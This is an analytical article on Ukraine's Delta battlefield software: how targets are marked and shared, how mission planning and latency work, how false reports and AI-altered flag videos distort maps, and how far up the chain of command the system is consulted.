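A marker becomes more useful as its history grows. When the officer clicked on the howitzer's marker, a panel showed when it was first seen, how often Ukrainian units had attacked it and which units had done so. The next unit can use this to avoid wasting drones on a wreck or repeating an approach that has already failed. Méheut and Konovalova compare the problem with Afghanistan, where American units often repeated their predecessors' mistakes because nobody had passed the information on properly.

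The regiment also told them that Delta had once pieced together scattered sightings and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. They credit the software but don't explain what it did. An algorithm may have linked the reports. An analyst may equally have done so without AI, by noticing on the units' shared map that several minor sightings, each meaningless to the unit that reported it, lay close together.

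### Three drones and two more units

Once the marker was on the map, someone had to decide who would attack the target. Méheut and Konovalova don't identify the person who ordered the launch. Delta handles this step through Target Hub, which Euromaidan Press describes as the module for drawing up target lists and assigning strikes directly on the map. Radio Svoboda adds that it divides targets among neighbouring units so that they don't needlessly hit the same one twice. Target Hub appears to have grown out of the engagement software that Delta's developers had not yet finished in late 2024.

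The handover after the miss shows what such a module is for. A radio message could have given the other two teams the coordinates, but the video also showed them the target, the ground around him, and how the first drone had failed. The duty officer chose to send the video, and Delta's contribution was to get it quickly to people outside the regiment.

When several units fly drones over the same stretch of trees, the drones can compete for radio frequencies, and a Ukrainian jammer may bring one down. The Mission Control module is meant to prevent this. It looks like a spreadsheet, in which drone operators enter the time, place and purpose of each flight, such as reconnaissance, a strike or correcting artillery fire. By late 2024 they were planning about 106,000 missions a month with it. The module has since given higher headquarters more influence over the crews, because a headquarters can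 assign them zones and flight paths and coordinate them with electronic warfare and air defence units.

Crews cannot plan every flight in advance, especially when they launch in a hurry to catch a running man. Another module, UA DroneID, helps soldiers tell Ukrainian drones from Russian ones in flight, much as transponders identify aircraft.

Finally, Delta's records feed the official count of results. The ministry claimed more than 130,000 verified hits in the two months after the August 2025 order, a quarter of them on people. That is a little over 2,000 a day, which matches the daily figure Shmyhal gave when he signed the order, but the match shows only that the ministry's numbers are consistent with one another. The ministry counts targets "destroyed or damaged", and Ukrainian drones would have hit many of them without a shared map.

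The regiment's attack did not require software to choose the target, the drone or the timing. As of August 2026, commanders had not yet tested SPECTR, a chatbot-style assistant that connects to Delta.

### Twenty minutes becomes five

Supporters of Delta say above all that it saves time. The most specific evidence comes from a battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps, a different formation from Pyrotechnician's, who told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position and now come within three to five.

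The difference matters a great deal against a moving target. A soldier walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in 20 minutes, and between 250 and 420 metres in three to five. After 20 minutes the gunners are firing at a place he left long ago, but after three to five a drone crew that has kept him in view can still correct their aim.

NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presents the officer's estimate as a general effect of Delta on drone strikes, but the officer was talking about artillery and drawing on one battalion's experience. The officer's "once" could mean 2022 or 2015, and Ukrainian forces have changed much else since either date. More drones now watch the front and correct artillery fire, and gunners have used Kropyva to work out their aim. The estimate is believable and fits with the radio chains that frustrated Aerorozvidka in 2014, but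 it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Delta.

Detection software such as Avengers can have had little direct part in it, because the officer's 20 minutes begin when a unit reports a position, after the target has been found. The report then reaches the artillery unit, which checks it, someone decides to fire, and the crew calculates the shot. A shared map shortens the start of this process by replacing several radio calls with one entry.

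AI may well save time earlier, between a target coming into view and somebody noticing it. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Crow, who took part in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, credited AI with finding vehicles there so quickly, but that is one participant's impression. The ministry's figures do not show how much time AI saves at this stage either, because the 2.2 seconds would have to be compared with how long a person at the same screen would have taken.

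The ministry has made one claim about the speed of the system itself, announcing under Shmyhal that Delta had become 45% faster over three months at delivering target data to users. It did not say how long delivery took before. If a marker used to take ten seconds to reach a neighbouring unit, it would now take about seven, a negligible difference in an attack that lasts several minutes. If it used to take two minutes, the gain would be about 37 seconds.

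### The satellite link

A drone's video passes through several connections to reach the bunker. A radio signal carries it from the drone to the crew's ground station. From there it travels over the internet, often by Starlink, to Delta's servers abroad, and then back to the command post. When Russian jamming cuts the radio signal, nobody sees the video. If the crew loses its internet connection, it can still see the running soldier but the duty officer cannot, so the crew goes back to reading out coordinates by radio. If the command post loses its own connection, it loses the video, but other headquarters can still watch.

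Video puts the most demand on the connection. Delta Tube offers full HD video, which needs several megabits per second for as long as the drone is filming. A marker is just a position, a label and perhaps a photograph, so it can get through on a poor connection. When the connection deteriorates, the live video is therefore likely to fail before the map does, and the automatic frames will disappear with it because the software has no video to search.

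For this reason, Lee gives Starlink much of the credit that others give to Delta. Units use Vezha and Delta to collect, process and pass on what the drones see, he told Radio Svoboda, but they can do it quickly because of the satellite link. He thinks Ukraine's position would be considerably worse without it. The speed that the Khartiia officer described, a matter of minutes, may be due as much to Starlink as to the map or the software that runs on it.

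Putting the detection software on the drone would remove some of this dependence. The ministry announced plans to do so in 2024, and two years later Euromaidan Press reported that models trained on Avengers data could keep a drone on course after its operator had marked a target, and could also search a defined area for targets. Such a drone should be able to finish an attack after losing contact with its crew. But it can't put a marker on the map until the connection returns, so if it misses, neighbouring units will not know the target was there.

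## Where does the shared map mislead, and how do officers check it?

A marker on Delta's map can be wrong because software has mislabelled an object, the object has moved or appears twice, or Russian forces have staged something to fool Ukrainian cameras. Ukrainian units have also misreported their own positions, which has done the worst publicly recorded damage of any of these errors. A photograph exposes only some of them, so officers need more than one kind of check.

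### Mistaken and outdated entries

The software's mistakes are fairly easy to catch if a person looks at the picture before anything goes on the map, as the duty officer in Pyrotechnician's bunker did. But detections from fixed cameras can reach the map without anyone reviewing them, and a drone crew could then launch before anyone has looked at the attached photograph.

Delta's map was unreliable long before software began adding to it. TechRadar reports that unchecked entries on the early version made it hard for commanders to tell whether reported equipment was real. The developers then added cameras and satellite images to check users' reports against. Each enemy object also has the image and source details that CSIS described, and analysts in the situational centres can compare reports from several units, which a gunner engaging a target has no time to do.

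A marker on the shared map can be out of date even when the photograph attached to it is genuine, because the crew may have towed the howitzer away since. Fresh imagery helps with things that change slowly. *See more, plan more precisely*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the military added more than 1,700 orthophotos to Delta in July 2026. These are reconnaissance drone images that match the scale and coordinates of a map, so an analyst can lay one over an old marker and see whether a trench has grown or a bridge is gone. But 1,700 a month is about 55 a day for a front more than 1,000 kilometres long, and a mobile gun can leave minutes after the drone has passed.

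The number of entries also limits checking by hand. Troops add 8 million objects to the map every month, by the ministry's count. Spending one minute on each would take about 4,400 hours of work a day, or more than 550 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Public accounts of Delta don't give the number of analysts or the share of entries they reject. Presumably the analysts concentrate on the objects that somebody intends to attack.

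### Three reports or one?

Duplicate entries can make a doubtful sighting look confirmed. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that a Russian gun is hidden in a certain wood, which in odds is 1 to 4. A drone crew then reports a gun there. How far this should change his mind depends on the report's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving such a report if the gun is there, divided by the probability of receiving it if the wood is empty. If crews report a gun in 80% of the woods that contain one and in 20% of those that don't, the ratio is 4. The officer then multiplies:

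new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If each report multiplies the odds by 4, one report raises them from 1:4 (20%) to 1:1 (50%), and three independent reports raise them to 16:1 (94%).

Suppose three officers in different headquarters watched the same drone feed and each entered the gun on the map. The map shows three reports, but all three come from one drone, so the probability that the gun is there is still 50%. An officer who treats the reports as independent would expect about one in 17 strikes on such targets to hit an empty wood, when half of them will.

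Delta's video sharing makes it easier to mistake several reports from one drone flight for independent confirmation, because one stream can reach many command posts. The source information attached to each object on the map should reveal when the reports refer to the same flight. It helps less when separate crews are misled by the same thing, as when two drones film the same decoy.

### Small groups and the front line

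The position of a front line, unlike that of a gun, is partly a matter of judgement. The line implies that each army's soldiers are on their own side of it. The Kyiv Independent's *Where is Ukraine's front line?* (2025) explains why this became less and less true during 2025. Ukraine was short of infantry, so its positions were far apart, and some commanders reported large areas with no infantry at all. Russian troops moved forward in groups of one to three. They often walked past the first Ukrainian position instead of attacking it and looked for drone crews further back.

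In its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 27, 2025*, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front, cited Viktor Trehubov, a Ukrainian military spokesman. He described groups of five Russian soldiers who slipped behind Ukrainian lines, waited for others to join them and then attacked in several directions at once. Infantry from each side could end up behind the other.

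Most public maps shade contested areas as a "grey zone". This used to be the empty ground between two trench lines, but it now often covers a wide belt of overlapping positions. Emil Kastehelmi of Black Bird Group, a Finnish volunteer mapping team, told The Kyiv Independent that when his group colours an area as Russian, this means only that the Russians generally have more control there. Delta's markers can show individual sightings, but a reader still has to judge whether three Russians in a cellar mean a village is lost. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned of the same misreading, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances*.

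The uncertainty also makes it easier to delay reporting bad news. A brigade commander who learns that two Russians have passed his trenches may expect a drone to kill them by evening, leaving him nothing to report. If they survive and others join them, he has to explain why he didn't report the first two.

### Dobropillia

In August 2025 Russian groups advanced more than 15 kilometres through Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia, in Donetsk region. DeepState, the Ukrainian group that publishes an online map of the front, noticed something was wrong and spent a day questioning soldiers. On 11 August it drew two large red prongs on its map. The Kyiv Independent writes that the infiltration had begun in earnest a couple of days earlier, but false reporting had kept the truth from the high command.

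The military told the public that only a few scouts and saboteurs had got through. DeepState's co-founder Roman Pohorilyi recalled that spokesmen put the number at 5 to 10, and that the next day the corps announced it had killed 150. Meanwhile, the command rushed some of its best troops to the area. A battalion commander who fought there told The Kyiv Independent anonymously that the command would have reacted later without DeepState's update, though he may not have known what other warnings headquarters had received.

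DeepState is normally slower than Delta. Ukrainian commanders estimate that its updates come two to three days after events, whereas neighbouring units can see a Delta marker almost immediately. But Delta shows a loss only if someone enters it. DeepState had an advantage at Dobropillia because it got information directly from its own contacts in units along the front, without depending on the chain of command.

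### What Syrskyi checks

A week later General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the Commander-in-Chief, acknowledged to the news agency RBC-Ukraine that false information about the state and position of individual units sometimes came directly from the combat zone. Ukrinform's *CinC Syrskyi on communication at front* quotes his explanation of the danger: a unit believes it has a neighbour on its right or left, but nobody is there, and the enemy appears from that side.

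His critics had made the same complaint for months. According to Gwara Media, DeepState alleged on 16 July that false reports accounted for much of the Russians' success. At the beginning of the year, Tatarigami, a Ukrainian officer who founded the analysis group Frontelligence Insight, had named false reporting and a lack of accountability among the army's main problems.

Censor.NET's *We use different sources of information for objectivity, including DeepState* reports that Syrskyi compared several sources, including DeepState, and received an update from the group during the interview. He did not treat its map as the final word because DeepState also makes mistakes, but he found it useful for learning which positions were in danger. He also used intelligence from foreign partners, direct contact with units, and reports from the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that flies many of Ukraine's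 drones. He said the branch's drones watched the whole front and could show whether soldiers were in their positions.

These sources overlap. DeepState's informants serve in Ukrainian units, so the same soldier may be the source of both a change on its map and a report to headquarters. Drone video is a better check on a brigade's claims because it doesn't depend on what the brigade has reported. Delta is not on Ukrinform's list, probably because it carries other people's reports and video and is not itself a source.

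### Siversk

Four months later Ukraine lost the town of Siversk, in the north of Donetsk region. The 54th Mechanised Brigade was defending the town, and the 10th Mountain Assault Brigade was to the south. Both had been reporting positions they no longer held, according to *Commanders of 54th and 10th brigades removed after loss of Siversk* (Kyrylenko and Petrenko, 2025), which cites three unnamed sources in the defence forces. Some of the positions had been empty for a long time.

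Thick fog covered the region in November and December. The sources said that in the last third of November, the 54th began to lose its ability to kill Russian soldiers as fast as they entered Siversk. In their example, 10 out of 15 attackers died, and the other five got deeper into the town and dug in. Six such attempts would put 30 Russians inside the town, even though the defenders could truthfully report after each one that they had killed two-thirds of the attackers.

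The 11th Army Corps, which commanded both brigades at Siversk, believed their reports. Its inspectors visited regularly but found no discrepancies because, the sources said, the units consistently concealed them. On 11 December the 54th Brigade was still publicly denying that the town had fallen. ArmyInform's *Siversk under Ukraine's control* (2025) repeated the brigade's claims that it had full control and that Ukrainian troops were destroying up to half of each assault group on the approaches, which implies that at least half of each group survived. Russia claimed to have taken the town on 12 December.

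Brigadier General Dmytro Bratishko, who led the regional command above the corps, was furious and demanded a Ukrainian flag over the town by almost any means, according to Kyrylenko and Petrenko's sources. Ground robots, which were in short supply, carried a flag to the 54th's drone operators, who flew it to the roof of the railway station. Attaching a photograph to a map marker would not have prevented this kind of error. The flag really was on the roof, but the picture would still have misled anyone who took it as proof that Ukraine controlled the town.

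The regional command took the sector from the 11th Corps, and the commander of the 54th was dismissed. The sources expected the commander of the 10th, who was receiving medical treatment, to be dismissed too. The corps commander, Serhii Sirchenko, was later removed as well, and Censor.NET's *Commander of 11th Corps, Sirchenko, was removed from his post* cites military sources who gave Siversk as one reason.

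Syrskyi has since confirmed the central allegation, saying in Censor.NET's *Measures have been taken against commanders who allowed loss of Siversk* that the commanders responsible "for a long time provided false information" and so allowed the loss. His statement is much stronger evidence than three anonymous sources. But he had reason to blame subordinates, since a shortage of infantry would reflect badly on the high command.

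The brigades' motive was probably fear of blame, although none of these accounts quotes them. A commander who admits that a trench is empty can expect an inspection, and perhaps an order to retake it with soldiers he doesn't have. If he keeps quiet, reinforcements might arrive before anybody notices. Bratishko's reported demand for a flag suggests that his subordinates expected him to react badly to bad news. Punishing false reports makes lying riskier, but commanders still have the same reasons to fear reporting a loss.

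The corps should have given the brigades' reports little weight. Suppose a brigade always reports "position held" when that is true, and still reports it nine times out of ten when the position has been lost. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so a corps that starts with a 20% belief that the position is held should raise it only to about 22%. Repeating the report every morning adds nothing, because the motive for a false report is the same each day.

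Fog may explain why the other checks Syrskyi described didn't expose the problem sooner. Drone crews can't tell whether a trench is empty when fog hides it, so commanders depend more on the brigade's reports. Syrskyi, Kyrylenko and Petrenko don't describe what Delta showed for Siversk. If the brigades entered the same positions in Delta as in their reports, neighbouring units would have seen a defended town on their tablets.

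### Flags for the camera

Since at least September 2025, some Russian soldiers have slipped into Ukrainian-held settlements and filmed themselves holding up flags, hoping that open-source mappers would mark the settlements as Russian-controlled. In 2026, Russian units and military bloggers began producing such videos without sending anyone in. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counted at least 35 videos between June and August that it suspected of AI alteration, with at least 8 in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software gave a confident verdict on only about ten of them.

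The makers of the fake videos use a video model to add soldiers and a flag to real footage of a settlement. Mappers usually test such a video by geolocation, which means matching its buildings and trees with satellite images to find where it was filmed. Because the settlement is real, the test gives the correct place and seems to confirm the claim, although the soldiers were never there. Errors in the people and flags reveal the fakes. In one video, the soldier's proportions were improbable, and in another a flag melted into a roof.

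These videos threaten Delta's map less than they threaten public maps. Delta draws mainly on Ukraine's own drones, cameras and soldiers, and a crew that doubts a flag can often send a drone to look, while an open-source mapper may have only the video. If such videos fool DeepState, Syrskyi's outside check becomes less reliable too. Pohorilyi said that when a flag appears, his team tries to learn whether the soldiers are alive, have dug in and can be reinforced before it redraws the map.

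ISW suggests that certain Russian units publish some of the videos to convince their own leadership that they have met its deadlines. One Russian blogger credited the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade with capturing seven settlements that lay more than 10 kilometres ahead of the actual Russian line. According to a Russian source that ISW cites, a general dismissed a regiment's commander in July after the regiment published an altered video.

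### Russia's false maps

In May 2026 a Ukrainian cartographer published what appeared to be a leaked Russian defence ministry map dated 9 April. It showed about a dozen settlements in the Orikhiv area of Zaporizhzhia region as captured. ISW had reason to think the map might be authentic but found no evidence that Russian troops had entered several of these places, including Orikhiv itself. Euromaidan Press' *ISW: Russian generals feed the Kremlin a false picture* (2026) reports that the closest Russian troops were about 3 kilometres from the town. ISW inferred from President Vladimir Putin's statements and demands that the command likely showed him such maps regularly.

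Russia greatly exaggerated its territorial gains in 2026. In April, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, claimed about 1,700 square kilometres since the start of the year. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 21, 2026* (2026) counted 715 square kilometres, or 42% of his figure, even including areas that Russian forces had only infiltrated or claimed without confirmation. By November, Moscow was claiming 6,500 square kilometres for the year while ISW estimated 73, according to TSN's summary of a Politico article. The April comparison is fairer because ISW's 73 is a net figure, which subtracts ground that Ukraine retook.

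False maps also affect the fighting. Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces, said Russian assault units near Orikhiv had reported capturing two villages, Lukianivske and Mahdalynivka, and the Russian artillery had received maps showing them as taken. When assault troops then asked for fire on the Ukrainians in those villages, the gunners refused, according to Censor.NET's *Occupiers are submitting false reports to their command*. Voloshyn has an interest in making the Russians look foolish, but Russian military bloggers have described similar failures. They complain of pointless assaults on places the maps already show as captured, and in September 2026 some blamed false reports for losses near Lyman, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian milbloggers blame false reports as Ukraine advances near Lyman* (2026).

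One false claim can also make another necessary. Russian leaders said their troops held half of Kupiansk in August 2025, two-thirds in October and all of it in November. By late December, Ukrainian forces had largely cleared the town. Trehubov pointed out a year later that Moscow had never withdrawn the claim. *The occupiers cannot reconcile their maps with the actual front line* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Moscow therefore has to show its forces advancing somewhere beyond Kupiansk.

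The claims about Kupiansk came more than six months before ISW saw its first AI-altered flag video. Officers and politicians could produce a false map without AI, although AI later made the supporting evidence easier to fake. Ukraine's high command has also published misleading maps. On 22 November 2025 the General Staff released a map of the Pokrovsk area that appeared to be several months old, according to The Kyiv Independent. The two armies differ more in how their commanders responded. Syrskyi publicly admitted that he had received false reports and acted against the commanders at Siversk, while Gerasimov later claimed advances west of a town that his troops had lost.

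### Stolen accounts

An attacker with a soldier's login could read Delta's map and perhaps add to it. In The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*, a developer says that Russian hackers built a copy of Delta's login page in August 2022 and obtained the details of one user who signed in there. In November they announced their success on the Instagram page of Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then head of the armed forces, after hacking that page too. The Record reports that they got only limited access to information.

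The phishing messages of December 2022 were more convincing because the attackers sent them from a ministry employee's real address and disguised the malware as an update to security certificates. A ministry spokesperson said her team had stopped the attack at the preparation stage. Hackers still use Delta's name. ThaiCERT's *UAC-0145 Hackers Use ClickFix Technique and Fake Applications to Target Users* describes a group that posed as support under the account name "Delta_security" to make users fear for their accounts.

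Ukraine's Ministry of Defence regularly stresses that the system itself is secure. Its *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling* reports a review of more than 160 requirements that found no deviations. But phishing targets the user, who may be tired and typing on a personal phone. The Record also mentions software that looks for suspicious behaviour, which could catch an intruder who has a valid password.

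The hackers in these reports tried to steal information, and none of the reports describes a hacker adding or moving markers. A false marker from a stolen user account would be hard to spot because its source information would name a real soldier. An officer could still expose it by contacting that soldier through another channel.

### What officers trust the map for

No public survey seems to measure how much Ukrainian officers trust what they see in Delta. The ministry survey that CSIS cited in 2024 ranked systems by use, but soldiers may use a map every day while doubting much of it. Officers' actions are better evidence of their trust than that ranking.

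Officers act quickly on enemy markers, as Pyrotechnician's regiment did while Méheut and Konovalova were watching. This is reasonable even if many markers are wrong, because a mistake usually wastes a drone and the crew's camera shows whether the target is there before the drone strikes. A mistake is more serious when somebody has marked a Ukrainian vehicle as Russian, so the last look through the camera matters most then.

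A wrong entry about friendly troops can lead to losses in the neighbouring unit, and often no camera is pointed at the position when someone relies on the entry. Syrskyi's list of cross-checks concerns this kind of information. Pyrotechnician's praise for the map suggests that some commanders also rely on it to track friendly troops, but he may be thinking mostly of units under his own command, whose positions he can check himself.

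The ministry has started to replace some written reports with records of what crews do. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then defence minister, ordered every drone crew to log its aircraft, launch point, route and task in Mission Control, so that commanders would no longer depend on hand-compiled summaries, according to UNN's *Для війська запускають Mission Control для управління дронами у DELTA*. By September troops were entering more than 1.8 million mission results a month, up from about 196,000 at the start of the year, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Fedorov said artillery would be next. Drone crews can still enter false information, but a flight often leaves video to check the entry against. An infantry position leaves no such record, so headquarters still needs a drone overhead or an officer willing to report that the trench is empty.

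## How high in Ukraine's chain of command is Delta consulted?

There is far less public evidence about whether anyone at a headquarters in Kyiv uses Delta's map than about its use at the front. Headquarters staff also depend on what others have entered, while a drone crew that doubts a marker can fly over and check it. The table lists access, briefings and decisions separately because evidence of one doesn't prove the others.

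| Level | Access to Delta | Display in briefings | Decisions based on Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion, regiment | Yes | Yes, on command post screens | Yes, for individual strikes |
| Brigade, corps | Yes | Probable, but no detailed account | Zones and tasks for drone crews |
| Task force | Yes, at least to drone data | No public account | No public example |
| General Staff, Commander-in-Chief | Yes, at least to drone data | No public account | No public example |
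| Stavka | Approved Delta for all forces in 2024 | No public account | No public example |
| President | One press claim, without a source | An electronic map in September 2025, software unnamed | No public example |

### Battalions, brigades and corps

At the bottom of the chain, the evidence is first-hand. Two reporters watched a regiment's duty officer mark a Russian soldier on the map and pass the target to other units. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper summarising an investigation by Le Monde, reports that Delta has about 250,000 users. It also reports that soldiers believe a shared picture of the battlefield closed gaps through which Russian troops used to slip into Ukrainian lines. The shared picture can only close those gaps if neighbouring units report their positions truthfully, and the brigades at Siversk did not report theirs truthfully.

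CSIS describes access to Delta as tiered, with each level of command having its own rights to the system's data. The ministry has not published these rights, but in a typical tiered system a platoon commander might see enemy positions and nearby friendly units, while a corps would also see all its brigades and the reserves behind them. Such limits reduce what the Russians can learn from one captured phone. The official phrase "all levels" does not specify how much each level can see, and a battalion and the General Staff can both have accounts but see quite different maps.

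Corps headquarters can also give instructions through Delta by assigning zones in its Mission Control module. If crews from two neighbouring brigades keep flying into each other's airspace, the headquarters above them can give each brigade its own zone in which to plan its crews' flights. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* describes this division of areas between units and higher headquarters. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users* adds that the module coordinates tasks in real time.

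Units used the module lightly at first. When the ministry opened it to all Delta users, just over 300 units had tried it and were completing about 900 missions a day, or three per unit. The much higher monthly figure that CSIS gave in late 2024 was for planned rather than completed missions. After Mykhailo Fedorov ordered crews to record their flights, they filed more than 150,000 reports between the end of January and early March 2026, roughly 4,000 a day.

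The order also changed how information moves up the chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* reports that the army abolished standard forms 5.31 and 5.32, on which units had recorded their drone activity. A busy unit could spend several hours filling them in, and each headquarters then had to send them on to the next. Mission Control now turns the crews' entries into a dashboard within minutes. Commanders from battalion level to the General Staff can open it at the same time, as can the Ministry of Defence. The ministry says all corps and task forces were using the module two months after its launch.

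This is the best public evidence that headquarters above the brigade work in Delta. They can use the software to communicate their decisions about which zones to assign. But the ministry gives no example of a corps commander moving a brigade because of something on the dashboard. The dashboard also covers drones, while the hardest decisions in 2025 concerned infantry.

### The General Staff and the Stavka

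The General Staff therefore has access to at least one part of Delta, but it is less clear how its officers use it. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*, the minister promised commanders monthly rankings and statistics for entire corps, so that they would no longer have to rely on intuition for future decisions.

Accounts of General Oleksandr Syrskyi's routine as Commander-in-Chief suggest he learned about the front mainly from people. According to ČT24's *Drapatyj do ukrajinské armády „přinesl svobodu“ a vypracoval válečný plán*, a Czech summary of Ukrainska Pravda's reporting, he listened to reports from all his commanders every day and then gave instructions. He also compared sources such as DeepState and drone video. He may have had Delta open during these reports, but none of the accounts mentions it.

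Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi replaced him as commander-in-chief. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the change on 21 July 2026, five days after protests began over Fedorov's removal as defence minister, according to *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2026) by OSW, a Warsaw research centre. Drapatyi ended the daily sessions, which had taken several hours. One senior officer said the new chief wanted statistics and an analysis of problems instead of the usual account of events. Mission Control produces such statistics, but ČT24 doesn't report where Drapatyi gets his.

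Drapatyi's choice of deputy is stronger evidence that he values Delta. Militarnyi's *DELTA Architect Artem Martynenko Becomes Drapatyi's Deputy* (2026) reports that the defence minister signed the appointment on 1 September and that Martynenko's duties include digitising the army. Martynenko is Delta's chief architect and started working on it in 2015 as a student at a military institute. Others in the top command can now ask him what Delta shows. But Drapatyi may have appointed him because the brigades need better software, without planning to use it himself.

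An official message in October 2025 made a fairly modest claim for Delta's role in important decisions, calling analytics and battlefield information an "additional but indispensable tool", according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. The word "additional" implies that commanders also use something else, which fits what is known of Syrskyi's routine.

The Stavka endorsed Delta in August 2024, but that is not evidence that its members use it daily. Militarnyi attributes the decision to Delta's effectiveness on the battlefield, which the members could have learned about from a report. Establishing that the Stavka itself consults the map would require someone who attends its meetings to describe one.

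### An electronic map for the president

The closest thing to such a description comes from Zelensky. On Friday, 19 September 2025, he told journalists about a briefing held the day before on the counteroffensive near Dobropillia, which by his account had begun on 21 August, after the Russian breakthrough there. Ukrinform's *Captured enemy maps show that Russians misled their command* quotes him as saying he saw "the electronic version of the location of our forces and equipment". He also saw captured Russian maps, which in his words showed "the opposite" where Ukrainian troops had regained positions.

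Neither Ukrinform nor Katsimon (2025), in *Zelenskyy: Seized maps show that Russians deceive their own command*, names the software. Katsimon translates the same remark as the deployment of personnel and assets "in electronic form". Delta is the most likely source, because the defence minister had made it the army's only channel for data exchange six weeks earlier. But staff officers could have used another program or prepared a slide from several sources.

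The remark therefore shows that the president saw a digital picture of Ukrainian positions in a briefing, but it doesn't connect the picture to any decision. Zelensky told the journalists about the maps to argue that middle-ranking Russian commanders were deceiving their superiors. A disagreement between two maps can't alone show which one is wrong, and a president who sees only the finished picture is unlikely to notice that a trench shown as occupied is empty.

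Zelensky also gets much of his information through conversation. In his evening address of 26 September, published on the presidential website as *Putin Lies to the Leaders Who Still Talk to Him* (2025), he said he had received reports from the Commander-in-Chief and the Chief of the General Staff and had spoken to the defence minister. The two generals decided what went into their reports, including any information from Delta.

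### What Zelensky said about Delta

The next day, 27 September 2025, Zelensky explained why foreign leaders thought Ukraine was losing villages that it still held. Interfax-Ukraine's *Delta system only tracks enemy in specific settlements* (2025) quotes him on the programs that American intelligence and the Ukrainian military use, with Delta as his example: "We see and the program records where the enemy has entered." He said the program does not record that the intruders are a sabotage and reconnaissance group, or that they will soon be dead.

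He then described a scenario in which three to five Russians enter a village and Ukrainian troops kill them by evening. By then, he said, American officials "have already shown President Trump that the village is occupied in Ukraine again". He said that European leaders and people in Ukraine got the same impression.

His main point is correct. Suppose that on ten days in a month, a new group of five Russian soldiers enters a village. If drones kill every group by nightfall, the village remains Ukrainian. If three groups survive, 15 soldiers are hiding in the cellars at the end of the month. The map gains the same ten entries in both cases. A Ukrainian analyst could often tell the cases apart by also checking the strike records stored in Delta, but a foreign analyst who received only the points of entry could not.

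The example also shows that the argument can make Ukraine's position look better than it is. The argument depends on the intruders being dead by evening, but many near Dobropillia that August survived longer. Zelensky has his own reason to prefer the optimistic reading, because partners who believe Ukraine is losing may press it to give up land.

Later accounts made his remarks more dramatic. Euromaidan Press, citing Ukrinform, wrote that Russia manipulates the information in Delta. In Interfax-Ukraine's quotations, he says that accurate entries were misread and accuses nobody of tampering with them. The Euromaidan Press article also claims, without a source, that Delta allows the president to watch the front in real time. The quotations do not support that either. His "we see" could mean that he looks at Delta himself or that Ukraine does. At the least, he understood Delta's markers well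 enough to explain them.

It is also uncertain whether the picture that reached Trump came from Delta. Zelensky mentioned Delta alongside American programs without saying which of them produced the picture. The United States has its own satellites and analysts, and Moscow was offering its version directly. Zelensky said in *Dobropillia Counteroffensive Has Thwarted Russia’s Summer Offensive Campaign* (President of Ukraine, 9 October 2025) that the Russians had told the American side they would occupy most of the Donbas by September, and had later moved the date to November. An official who had heard this might believe, without seeing any map, that a village had fallen.

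Misread villages cannot explain every pessimistic judgement either. Euromaidan Press cites, as an example of the problem, an estimate by Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg that Russia occupied 65% of Donetsk region. The region covers about 26,500 square kilometres. Wrongly counting a village and its fields as Russian might add ten square kilometres, or 0.04 percentage points, so it would take more than 25 such mistakes to raise the estimate by one point. These mistakes matter more to an official following one battle, because wrongly counting a village as lost can make a successful defence look like a defeat.

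A partner that uses Delta does not necessarily get access to Ukraine's battlefield map. *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Germany will adapt the system for its own forces but will not have access to Ukrainian combat data.

### Orders for a single squad

With Delta's shared map, a drone team can act without waiting for brigade headquarters. A general can also use the map to examine a single trench without going through the corps or brigade, and decide that the trench is in the wrong place.

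*Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* (Kyrylenko and Romanenko, 2025), published by Ukrainska Pravda in June 2025, quotes a source in the defence forces who said the General Staff was sending out coordinates for positions held by a single squad of about ten soldiers. The source considered this a job for a platoon commander at most. The orders came with a warning that anyone who failed to set up the position would face criminal charges. The newspaper also reported that Syrskyi had rejected a proposal to rearrange the defensive line near Kostiantynivka and free troops for a more threatened area.

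The sources were anonymous, and some clearly preferred Drapatyi, whose relations with Syrskyi were cold. But ČT24 reports that more than a year later, a senior figure again told Ukrainska Pravda that Syrskyi had given brigade commanders coordinates for their positions. Both accounts come from the same newspaper, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither report mentions Delta or any other software.

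Threats of this kind from Syrskyi's own headquarters could also have encouraged the false reports that he complained about two months later.

Dmytro Hlushchenko, a former battalion commander in the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, gave a more detailed account from lower in the chain of command in an interview that Texty.org.ua published in August 2026. Describing the fighting near Huliaipole a year earlier, he said that when a sector came under pressure, higher headquarters sent officers, whom soldiers called *dopomahatory* ("helpers"), to the command posts below them. He had no trouble with the helpers at his own post, but said that those at the brigade's post humiliated the brigade commander in front of his staff and took over the battle, although the commander remained responsible for the result.

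According to Hlushchenko, most of these officers had spent the war in headquarters and knew the fighting from monitors and video streams. They kept demanding that he find reserves and retake lost positions, when he had 100 infantrymen left for 14 kilometres of front. He said half the points they wanted held had been drawn on the map without regard to the real situation.

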